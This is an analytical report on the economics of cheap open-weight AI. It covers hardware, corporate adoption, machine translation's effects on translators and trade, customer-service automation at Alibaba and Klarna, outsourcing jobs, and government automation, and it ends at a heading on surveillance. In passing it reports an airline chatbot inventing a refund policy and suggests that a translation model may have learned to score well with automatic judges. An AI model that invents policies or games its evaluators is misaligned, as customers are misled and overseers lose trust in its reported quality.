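A model's size largely determines what hardware it needs. Open-weight models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and fits on a laptop. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October and calls the most capable American open-weight model so far, has 816 billion parameters and needs about 400 gigabytes. It runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026).

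Two desktop computers are affordable for a small newsroom or a district council, but can't serve many people at once. A machine that writes 20 tokens a second produces about 1.7 million a day. The American telephone company AT&T uses 45 billion a day, so it needs data centres.

Setting up a model also takes skilled people. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes how companies have to choose a model, test it, adapt it and check the download for malicious software. A ministry without such staff may find it easier to rent a model, even if downloading one looks cheaper.

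### What buyers do

AT&T has moved much of its AI work to open models. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, told Tan (2026, *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*) that open models accounted for 20% of the company's AI use by May 2026 and 40% a few months later. He said the company was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. According to Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*, open models now do all the summarising and analysis of its customer service calls.

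AT&T also uses software that estimates how hard an employee's request is and sends the easy ones to cheaper models. This cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56%, while quality fell by 2%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). That is a good trade when mistakes do little harm, but a 2% drop could matter a lot if some of the requests concern payments.

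The dating app Tinder had a different reason to economise. Its projected annual spending on AI rose from about $1 million in January to about $10 million in July, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 이's *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (2026). Tinder has started to move some requests from non-technical users to open-weight models. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, considers closed frontier models good enough for about 90% of its tasks, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). He wasn't claiming that open models already are. But if he is right, Tinder will have little reason to pay for anything better once open models reach today's frontier.

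Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that even Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, has switched to models it built on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Harvey's gross margin had fallen from about 50% to minus 50% by June because of what it paid for models, and it turned positive after the switch.

The broadest figures come from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from applications to whichever model the customer chooses. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens, up from less than 10% in December, but received 14% of estimated spending. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculates that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much on average as one from an open-weight model.

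Customers evidently still think some work needs the best models. In July, Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). In coding, the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Customers can switch models on the gateway by changing one line of code, so habit explains less of this spending pattern than it would elsewhere.

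### What one gateway can't show

Such a gateway's users are mostly developers who already want to compare models, so they probably switch more readily than other buyers. Fortune (2026) cites data from the expense platform Ramp showing that only 6.1% of its customers that spend money on AI paid for services that host open models in July. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's own gateway ran an open-weight model in June. Such models already handled 29% of the tokens, but a few heavy users can account for much of the volume.

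Tokens are also a poor measure of how much work a model does. Kimi K3 uses about twelve times as many tokens per request as Moonshot's earlier K2.5, so the open-weight share of tokens would rise if customers switched from K2.5 to K3 for the same tasks. Vercel estimates spending from list prices, which ignores discounts. Its July figures for open-weight models cover only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only when those companies serve their own models.

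When a company runs a model on its own machines, its requests to that model don't pass through Vercel's gateway. AT&T uses open models from Google, Meta and Nvidia, partly in its own data centres, so Vercel's figures could leave out its entire switch to them. The figures may overstate how many buyers have changed models while also leaving out the buyers who have become most independent.

### Training, renting and downloading

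An actor that trains its own model does not depend on another developer, but few can afford to train one near the frontier. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing alone in 2020. Two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, but by then more capable models existed. Many organisations, including AT&T, now train a published model further on their own data, which costs less than training a new one.

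Renting gives an actor the best available model immediately, but the developer can set conditions, raise the price or refuse. The US government's order against Anthropic in June was one example of refusal. Contract terms can also restrict access without a government order. JPMorgan removed Claude from its Hong Kong staff's tools because of the wording of Anthropic's licence, and Goldman Sachs had made a similar decision, Fortune (2026) reported in June.

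A brief loss of access can have lasting effects. When Fable 5 returned in July, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway soon matched its level before the suspension, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Many of the earlier teams had presumably found an adequate alternative.

Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, but its licence may restrict commercial use, and it doesn't improve. The lack of improvement would be a serious problem for a bank that has to detect new kinds of fraud, but it may not matter to a health ministry that uses the model to read foreign newspapers, since a model that translates well enough today will do the same in five years.

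Many users rent open-weight models instead of running them on their own hardware. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* describes companies that use Chinese models through American hosts, which keeps their data in the United States. A host can refuse a customer, but because the weights are public, the customer can go to another host or download the model. To cut someone off completely, a government would have to stop every host from serving them and keep them from getting suitable hardware.

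### What could slow the spread

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed American licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to access Nvidia chips they couldn't import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

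If a new open-weight model is three months behind when it appears and the next one comes six months later, users of the first are nine months behind by the time they can upgrade. If the next one takes a year, they are 15 months behind. Other developers will release models in between, which would reduce the effect of one company's delay, but the rule also applies to its Chinese competitors.

American officials also want to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation lets a follower benefit from the leader's spending without spending as much itself, so blocking it could lengthen the lag, though it is uncertain by how much. In Reuters' *China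 taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

A newspaper that already transcribes interviews with a downloaded model loses nothing from either measure, but one waiting for an open model that can investigate company accounts on its own may wait longer.

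The spread also depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. Meta set aside its open Llama models, which left Chinese companies with the most popular open models, and then returned to publishing weights in August. In October it kept its best model, Muse Wonder, closed, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta earns nothing directly from the open model. Other companies publish to sell hardware or advertising, and Nvidia, which sells the chips that run most AI, is paying $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main library of open models. Such companies have good reasons to publish a model that is adequate for most customers, but weaker reasons to publish their best. If Chinese developers also began to hold back their best models, Raschka's figures suggest that the lag would at first grow from about three months to about six.

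## What changes when machine translation is adequate and nearly free?

People who don't share a language can communicate if one learns the other's or if they use a go-between. The OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) counts translators, interpreters and machine translation among the go-betweens. Until recently, every good option was expensive, which helped some people and held others back. English speakers could sell, study and look for work in much of the world without learning another language. Translators made their living from the barrier. Rich states could train linguists to read foreign newspapers and intercepted messages, while poor ones mostly couldn't. Governments that controlled their own press also had some protection, because few of their citizens could read the foreign press.

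Cheap translation weakens these advantages, but how much depends on how good the translation has to be.

### Translators' jobs

When Google released its Translate app in 2010, the translations were much clumsier than today's. In 2025, the Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey estimated the app's effect on translators by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States. They found that translators' employment did worse where more people used Google Translate.

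This comparison would be misleading if people turned to the app because local translators were already retiring. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, which affects how much people use the app but can't affect translators' jobs in any other way. They found the same negative relationship between employment and the part of the app's use that this variable explains, which a shortage of translators can't have caused. A range of placebo tests supported this result.

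According to Coconote, an automatic note-taking service, every 1% increase in machine translation use reduced growth in translators' employment by about 0.7 percentage points, or about 28,000 fewer translators in total. These figures are second-hand and only a rough guide. Employers also asked less often for every foreign language in the study (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German), including in many occupations besides translation.

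In an essay for Convoco, Frey points out that the American translation industry still grew, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That is a rise of 10%, while consumer prices rose by about 18%, so the industry shrank in real terms unless the figures already allow for inflation.

Some evidence points the other way. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* concludes that AI did not reduce demand for them in those years. Both results can be true. If trade and online video were increasing the need for translation, vacancies could hold steady even while machines took some of the new work. Comparing places with more and less machine translation can reveal the growth lost to machines, but counting vacancies can't. The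 decline has since become easier to see. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, after a marked fall in the past five years.

Google Translate took work from professionals even when it was poor, because many customers had been buying more quality than they needed for lack of an adequate cheaper option. A hotel that wanted to understand a guest's letter had to pay for a polished translation or go without. A translation far below professional quality was enough for that purpose, and Google Translate could provide one early on.

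### What better translation did for exports

eBay provides the best evidence on trade. Latin American shoppers used its American site, where software translated their Spanish searches into English and the titles of the items back into Spanish. eBay relied on Microsoft's Bing Translator for this until 2014, when it introduced its own system, in May for searches and in July for titles.

In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) measured how much American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America changed after the switch. They then subtracted the change in those sellers' exports to other countries, to remove the effect of anything that affected all countries alike, such as the Christmas season. They estimated that the new system increased the number of items exported by 17.5% to 20.9%. The version published in *Management Science* gives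 an increase of 10.9%. Brynjolfsson told SciTechDaily that this was like "making the world 26 percent smaller" for trade in those goods.

This came from a modest improvement in translation. Three linguists judged translations of the 500 most common searches and accepted 84.4% of Bing's and 91.4% of eBay's. For example, Bing translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while eBay's system produced "women's clothing". Exports rose most for cheap items, items with long titles, products that vary a lot between sellers, and buyers with little experience of eBay. In all these cases, much of the effort of buying is working out what is on sale.

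The result shows that translation on eBay was already good enough to be useful in 2014, but that improving it still increased sales. However, the new system cut the share of rejected translations from 15.6% to 8.6%, which left less for later systems to improve.

### Whether bigger models still help translators

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested whether translators benefit from better models. He gave 300 professionals short texts to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each worked with one of 13 language models or with no AI. Three experienced translators graded the translations out of seven, and those averaging at least six earned a $2 bonus.

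Translating a text took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with any of the models, and the grades were about the same or slightly better. Each tenfold increase in the compute used to train the model cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.18 standard deviations. The slower half of the translators saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

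Professional translators, who have to correct whatever the model gets wrong, could therefore still benefit from better models than those of 2024. But weaker models already provided much of the benefit. Merali estimates that a model trained with about 10²³ operations provides 55% of the gain from the largest model he tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one trained with about 10²⁴ provides 73%. The largest models in the experiment used about 10²⁵. Open-weight models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a translator can now download a model that helps at least as much as the best one offered then.

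The translators in the experiment also earned more per minute with bigger models, because Merali paid a fixed price per text. Outside an experiment, customers can respond to faster work by paying less. Many agencies now send translators machine translations to correct, at a lower rate per word. If AI saves 31% of the time, as it did on average in Merali's experiment, an agency can cut the rate by 31% without changing what a translator earns per hour. If the agency halves the rate, hourly earnings fall by about 27%. The Financial Times reports that translators' pay has been falling relative to other workers' since about 2010.

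### How good the best systems are

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In 2025, the organisers chose difficult texts, such as opinion pieces instead of ordinary news reports. Human judges marked the mistakes in each passage and, for most languages, scored it from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, the judges preferred at least one machine translation. Fiction got the highest scores, perhaps because judges looking for mistakes don't penalise a dull style.

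Good and mediocre translation systems now score about the same on easy texts. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-weight translation model from the Canadian company Cohere. On a test from 2024, the model scored 80.6 and Google Translate scored 80.8. On the harder WMT test for 2026, the model scored 83.6 and Google Translate scored 68.2. On that harder test, the commercial service DeepL scored 81.4 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 79.5. Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters and fits on a good laptop when compressed, so a person with a laptop can come close to a leading specialist service even on hard texts.

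Software produced all these scores, using a different method for each test, so they are mainly useful for comparing systems on the same test. Cohere also used automatic judges to train its model, so the model may have learned to produce translations that such judges score highly. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but human judges placed it considerably lower.

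Because the usual tests have become too easy, *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,456 texts, recordings and images in 109 languages that leading systems get wrong. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated it into Czech with a word for female nurses. The free service and two expensive models can therefore fail in the same way, and when they do, paying for the best model doesn't help. The collection doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen, because contributors went looking for them.

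### News, brochures and contracts

A Czech who read about the nurses would probably be briefly puzzled but then understand. For readers who only want to know what a text is about, written translation between major languages seems to have no room left to improve. After the first of its five training steps, North Small Translate could already translate more than 90% of its training documents without major errors, according to an automatic judge.

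Translation models of this quality also fit on ordinary computers. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to shrink Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters that takes up 22.7 gigabytes. Several teams reduced it to between six and eight gigabytes with almost no loss of quality by automatic measures in the three language pairs tested. Attempts to shrink it much further by removing parts of the model ruined the translations.

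A company that prints a brochure needs a higher standard because customers will notice clumsy sentences. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, translations averaged 0.2 major mistakes per passage of about 100 words in Japanese and 1.7 in Icelandic. These averages include weak systems as well as the best one, but they may help explain why publishers still pay someone to correct the output. A better model still has some value here because it reduces the number of corrections.

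In a contract, a patient's record or a treaty, one mistake can do more harm than the whole translation is worth. Suppose a system seriously mistranslates one sentence in 1,000. A reader of foreign news will rarely be misled about anything important. But a contract of 200 sentences has an 18% chance of containing at least one such mistake, and a person who can't read the original has no way to find it. The parties need a qualified translator to check every sentence, which takes much of the time the machine saved.

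Specialist terms are especially difficult to translate in such texts. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) describes a contest in translating scientific texts between English and Turkish. A small model (4 billion parameters) trained for the task beat GPT-5.2 at using a glossary to correct complete translations. All the models were still far behind human experts at using the terms that experts prefer. A bigger general model may therefore help a hospital less than a small one trained on the hospital's own vocabulary, provided a person still checks the result.

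### Small languages and speech

Machine translation is still very poor for some languages with little written text. In the 2025 evaluation, the best system averaged 11.5 out of 100 for Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, and between 82 and 95 for every other language that judges scored on that scale. The four Maasai judges often disagreed, so the exact figure is unreliable, but no type of text scored above 18. A Maasai speaker who can't read a government notice in English still has to learn English or find someone who knows it.

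Who gets left out depends on more than the number of speakers. Bhojpuri, an Indian language that also has little training text, scored 94.5, probably because it closely resembles Hindi. Other small languages may be worse off than published results suggest. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* found that multilingual tests tend to overestimate how well language models handle languages with little data, because of the selection of languages tested.

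Companies have little commercial reason to fill these gaps in language coverage. North Small Translate covers 50 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Researchers can build systems for languages that companies ignore, but they still need enough text to train on and enough fluent speakers to check the results. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme of this year's conference, lists work on Nheengatu (spoken in the Amazon), Chakma (Bangladesh and India) and Ladin (the Italian Alps).

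Speech is also harder to translate than writing, even in well-resourced languages. The best system for Estonian scored 97 on fiction but 71 on short YouTube clips, and the best for Italian scored 87 and 72. This is partly because many systems first turn the speech into text, and any errors in that text carry over into the translation.

Live conversation should be harder still. The systems at WMT had the whole clip before they started, but an interpreter has to begin before the speaker finishes. In German, the verb often comes at the end of the sentence, so a live system has to wait for it or guess. A tourist can ask again, but a patient describing symptoms over the phone may not know that the doctor heard something different. People who can't read well depend most on speech, so they benefit least from good written translation.

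### Who gains and who loses

Exporters who work in a small language probably have the most to gain. A Latvian furniture maker could rarely afford a catalogue in 20 languages, while a multinational could. The multinational now saves money on translation but loses that advantage. eBay's experience supports this only indirectly, because the exporters in the main analysis were all American. They gained from better translation even though they already sold in English. eBay also gained, since it earns fees from sales and can spread the cost of one translation system over millions of sellers.

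Readers of small languages gain access to most of the world's journalism and research. Newspapers in those languages may lose some readers, because an Estonian paper now competes with foreign papers that its readers can read in Estonian.

A government that relied on its citizens' ignorance of foreign languages loses a barrier to foreign information that took no effort to maintain. It can still block foreign websites, but it has to find them one by one, and citizens may notice that it is hiding something. Cheap translation also helps governments monitor minorities, propagandists write for foreign audiences and reporters read foreign records.

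Intelligence services with few linguists catch up in their ability to read what they collect. But the largest services collect far more, and they probably have the largest backlogs of untranslated material. If so, cheap translation could make them more powerful, even though their linguists would give them less of an advantage. Translation lets a small state read every foreign newspaper, but it doesn't help the state intercept messages.

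### What a shared language adds

Countries that share a language trade more with each other, and economists have often used this to estimate the cost of language barriers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that such countries may also share other ties that increase trade. Britain and Australia, for instance, have similar laws and many family connections. If those ties explain most of the extra trade, translation alone will not produce it.

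The increase on eBay shows that language matters by itself, at least for simple purchases between strangers. But eBay publishes ratings of its sellers and helps buyers who don't receive what they paid for, so a shopper in Peru can buy a phone case from someone in Ohio without knowing or trusting the seller. Two companies planning a joint factory have no such protections, and their managers may need years of dinners and phone calls before they trust each other. A translation app can help at the first dinner, but a manager who speaks the other side's language can also follow the jokes and overhear what people say among themselves.

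Language skills may therefore become rarer but remain useful. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that employers wanted fewer people who spoke foreign languages even when machine translation was much worse than it is now. Students who see this have less reason to spend years learning Japanese. A company that still needs someone to win over clients in Osaka might then have to pay that person more.

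## Who gains when AI handles customer service and office work?

Most people who contact an online shop want to do one of a few things, such as find a late parcel, return a broken item or change an address. A written policy usually settles what the shop should do, so software can check many of the answers. A model can be useful without handling every case, because the worker or the model can pass unusual ones to someone else. These features suggest that the work is threshold-limited. Much office work, such as processing invoices or permit applications, shares them.

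### One request, step by step

A customer writes that her $40 kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The model first classifies the message as a refund request for damaged goods. The shop may have only a few dozen categories, and a cheap model will rarely misclassify a message like this.

The model then looks up the order. A better model helps little here, because the main difficulty is connecting the model to the shop's records. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), advisers at the cosmetics company used to spend 10 minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type one prompt. Much of that saving probably comes from connecting the systems behind those screens.

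Next, the model applies the policy and issues the refund. Ordinary software can enforce the deadline and the maximum amount, so the model can't exceed either limit by mistake. Checking everything the model tells the customer is harder. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, notes that Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot made up a refund policy. A better model should make fewer mistakes of this kind.

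A better model probably helps most with deciding when to involve a person. If the customer adds that the kettle gave her an electric shock, the shop may be selling a dangerous product, but a weak model might simply refund the $40. A model can also spend too long trying to help a customer who is getting angry.

Alibaba measured the effect of late handovers on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 workers who supervised an AI agent with 345 who answered every chat themselves. Only 5.8% of chats were standardised enough for the AI, though a simpler chatbot had already dealt with some easy questions. The AI started 11,069 chats and finished 35% of them without human help. The chats it finished alone took 65% less time than similar chats with human workers, and customers were no more likely to return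 with the same problem within a week. But those customers rated the service 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale.

When a problem was beyond the AI's abilities, a person usually took over early. The chat then took 19% longer than if a person had handled it from the start, but customers were about as satisfied. When the monitoring software brought in a worker only after detecting frustration, the chat took 41% longer, the rating fell by 0.93 points, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem rose by six percentage points. Workers who took over these chats wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought they could no longer satisfy the customer. Supervisors who stepped in on their own judgement, usually earlier, got better results. Alibaba might therefore gain more from a model that detects problems sooner than from one that can answer a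 few more questions.

### When AI advises the worker

AI can also suggest replies to a worker who remains responsible for the conversation. Even GPT-3, a model from 2020, was useful for this. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents for a large business software company. The company introduced a GPT-3 assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet.

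Customer service agents with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems per hour. The less skilled and less experienced agents solved 30% more, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six. Models as good as GPT-3 are now cheap enough for almost any company.

The assistant seems to have worked partly by passing the best agents' methods on to novices. This helps the company and the novices, but it also makes the best agents' skills less scarce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total employment, so they couldn't tell whether the best agents lost pay or whether the company later needed fewer people.

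In early 2024, Alibaba gave a similar assistant to a random half of 5,940 fairly new agents. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to it raised customers' ratings by only 0.04 points, but agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Using it raised ratings by an estimated 0.18 points. Weaker agents improved most. The top fifth of agents received lower ratings and more repeat contacts, apparently because they spent more time in other chats and left customers waiting.

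In Alibaba's two trials, the assistant made customers happier and the autonomous agent made them less happy, but neither noticeably changed the overall share who came back with the same problem, which was about 40% in both. Many of these problems probably depend on things outside the chat, such as whether a seller agrees to a refund, which a better model can't do much about.

Less skilled workers don't always benefit from AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial in which AI handled the routine opening of the sales conversation and left the difficult part to people. Less skilled agents reported stress and lower morale, while more skilled ones felt more motivated. AI may help novices by assisting with hard cases, but hurt them if it takes over the easy ones.

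### Klarna changes course

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is a well-known example of a company that overestimated what AI could do adequately. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, the equivalent of 700 full-time agents (Klarna, 2024). Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

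Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", Ivanova reports. Klarna started recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, beginning with a pilot of two freelance agents. The Independent reported that such remote workers would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced agents. Klarna also kept its AI assistant, which was doing the work of 853 agents by November, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025).

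Klarna seems to have been right that AI could handle simple questions, but not more complicated ones. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained about generic answers to complicated questions, and that Klarna had laid off people with valuable knowledge. Klarna maintains that satisfaction never dropped, but its comparison probably favored the AI because human agents got the harder questions. Wang and colleagues compared similar chats at Alibaba and found that customers clearly preferred people.

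The savings are also hard to find in Klarna's accounts. Fintech Takes points out that customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed. They fell by less in 2024, the year Klarna introduced the assistant, to $203 million. In the third quarter of 2025, these costs rose to $50 million, from $42 million a year earlier, even though Siemiatkowski said the assistant had saved $60 million. However, Klarna had 32% more active users, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

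### Who gets the savings

Imagine a shop that pays $5 for a person to answer each customer request. It buys an AI agent that costs 20 cents per request and settles 60% of requests. People handle the other 40%, at $6 each because they first have to read what the AI and the customer wrote. The average cost per request falls from $5 to $2.60. If one order in ten leads to a request, the shop saves 24 cents per order.

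If competing shops can all buy the same agent, some will lower their prices to attract customers and the others will have to follow. Customers then get most of the 24 cents. A shop with little competition can leave its prices unchanged and keep the money.

The supplier of the AI agent may also be able to take the savings. If only one supplier's agent can read the shop's customer records, that supplier can charge almost $2.60 per request instead of 20 cents, and the shop will still do better than if it used only people. Whoever gets the savings, the shop needs about half as much human work as before. Workers lose unless lower prices bring in many more orders or the remaining workers can demand higher pay.

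At Klarna, the savings were too small for customers to notice. Shoppers bought $128 billion of goods through Klarna in 2025. Even if the assistant had saved the whole $60 million that year, that would have been about five cents per $100 purchase. Figures in Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* imply that commission, mostly from shops, fell from 1.87% to 1.75% of the value of purchases. But interest income rose from 0.66% to 0.73%, so shops and shoppers together paid almost the same share as before.

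Klarna's owners have not gained much yet either. The company's banking group lost 1.3 billion kronor in 2025, after a profit of 0.3 billion in 2024, because credit losses and share-based pay rose. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported net income of $9 million on revenue of $1.04 billion.

The employees who stayed may have gained the most. In 2024, Siemiatkowski promised to use part of the savings from AI to raise pay faster (Fortune, 2024). Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* puts the resulting increase at 60%, and Klarna reports that its headcount fell by 49% between late 2022 and late 2025. These figures imply that total pay fell by about 18%. Average pay may have risen partly because lower-paid people left. The outsourced agents were not on Klarna's payroll, so they presumably got none of the increase.

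Suppliers keep less of the gain from AI when customers can easily switch. AT&T saved a lot by moving the summaries of its customer service calls to open models, so the developers of closed models couldn't keep that gain. A supplier that also stores a company's customer records is in a stronger position. Salesforce, which does this for many companies, launched an AI agent in 2024 at $2 per conversation. A conversation in which the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 costs only about 10 cents at list prices, even with Fable 5.2. Salesforce has other costs, but its price looks closer to the cost of having a person handle the conversation than to the cost of computing.

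In 2025, Salesforce also changed the terms of its messaging service Slack to stop other companies from copying and indexing messages in bulk, which makes it harder for a rival's AI to use them. By late 2025, Salesforce's AI agents were still bringing in only a little over $500 million a year, compared with about $41 billion for the whole company.

### The Philippines and India

Outsourcing companies in the Philippines and India built their business on adequate service at a low price, which AI agents also offer. The Philippine industry is still growing, despite a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that customer support jobs would be "totally gone", which Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. The industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed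 to kill this industry* (2026).

Most of these people work in contact centres. Quiambao (2026), in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, puts the Philippine sector at 1.68 million workers, and Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports that hiring is up 4%. Both rely on an industry association, which has an interest in sounding confident.

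Low wages may explain part of this growth. The industry earns about $21,000 a year per worker, or $10.50 an hour if each works 2,000 hours. If a worker handles six requests an hour, each request costs a foreign client about $1.75. An AI agent at $2 per conversation would save that client nothing, but it would save $3 per request for a company that pays $5 at home. High prices for AI agents therefore protect Filipino workers, who could lose that protection if AI suppliers compete on price.

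Even if the Philippine outsourcing industry keeps growing, it may not create many jobs. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that revenue is still rising while employment growth slows. The Straits Times identifies entry-level jobs as the main difficulty, which makes sense if AI takes the simple requests that new workers used to learn on. Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, cites an industry forecast of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in revenue by 2028, or growth of roughly 3% to 8% a year. The industry's strategy has shifted from hiring more people to AI skills and higher-value work (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026), which may not help school leavers who would once have started by answering phones.

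The Philippines could also lose some of its advantage in English. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant made agents' English more fluent, especially outside the United States. Workers in countries with lower wages and weaker English might then become good enough for foreign clients. AI may not be the only cause of any Philippine job losses, because the United States also plans to curb offshore call centres (The Star, *US plans to curb the call centre industry*, 2026).

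India depends more on software and back-office work, so both coding agents and customer service agents threaten it. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace outsourced tasks in both countries. In July 2025, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch rather than AI.

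When a shop in Ohio replaces customer service agents in Manila with AI, the savings go to the shop, its customers or a software supplier, which is probably American. The Philippines loses wages and tax revenue. Cheap AI can therefore help small companies compete with large ones while moving income from poor countries to rich ones.

### Benefits, permits and tax letters

Government offices also apply written rules to large numbers of similar cases. A ministry that can't afford enough clerks could use commodity AI to sort applications, check for missing documents, search old records and draft letters. People might then get permits in days instead of months, and officials would have fewer chances to demand bribes for speeding them up.

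Togo had no complete register of poor households when the pandemic began in 2020, so it used inexpensive software to choose who received part of its emergency aid. The software applied machine learning to satellite images and mobile phone data, and the government paid recipients through their phones. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and other researchers found that this method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the main alternatives, which relied on where people lived. But it excluded 9% to 35% more than a complete register would have.

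However, weak states usually lack the means to enforce their rules, as well as clerks and records. A tax office can now cheaply write to every landowner, but the letters will bring in little money if the owners know they can ignore them without penalty. Cheap administration probably strengthens a weak state most when it gives people something they want, such as a payment or a permit, because they then have a reason to cooperate.

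Government offices also have no competitors. Leggett warned that customers who get bad service eventually leave, but people can't take their benefit claims to another government. If an office replaces clerks with software that makes more mistakes, the government keeps the savings even though the mistakes harm applicants.

Automation went badly at Michigan's unemployment agency. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS used fixed rules, not a language model. One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who worked for the first half and claimed benefits for the second half could appear to have hidden income.

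The system sent its questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could automatically record them as fraudulent. The agency demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the amount. Many people found out only after the time to appeal had passed, when the agency started taking money from their wages or tax refunds. In 2017, the agency reviewed 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and concluded that 85% were wrong. Of the 22,589 findings that involved employees, 44% were also wrong.

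A better model would not have helped much, because the agency had chosen a bad rule and treated people who didn't respond as guilty. The accused needed someone with the authority to examine their cases before the agency took their money. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the accused could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. In a country without independent courts, the government could have kept the money.

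## How good must AI be to watch a population?

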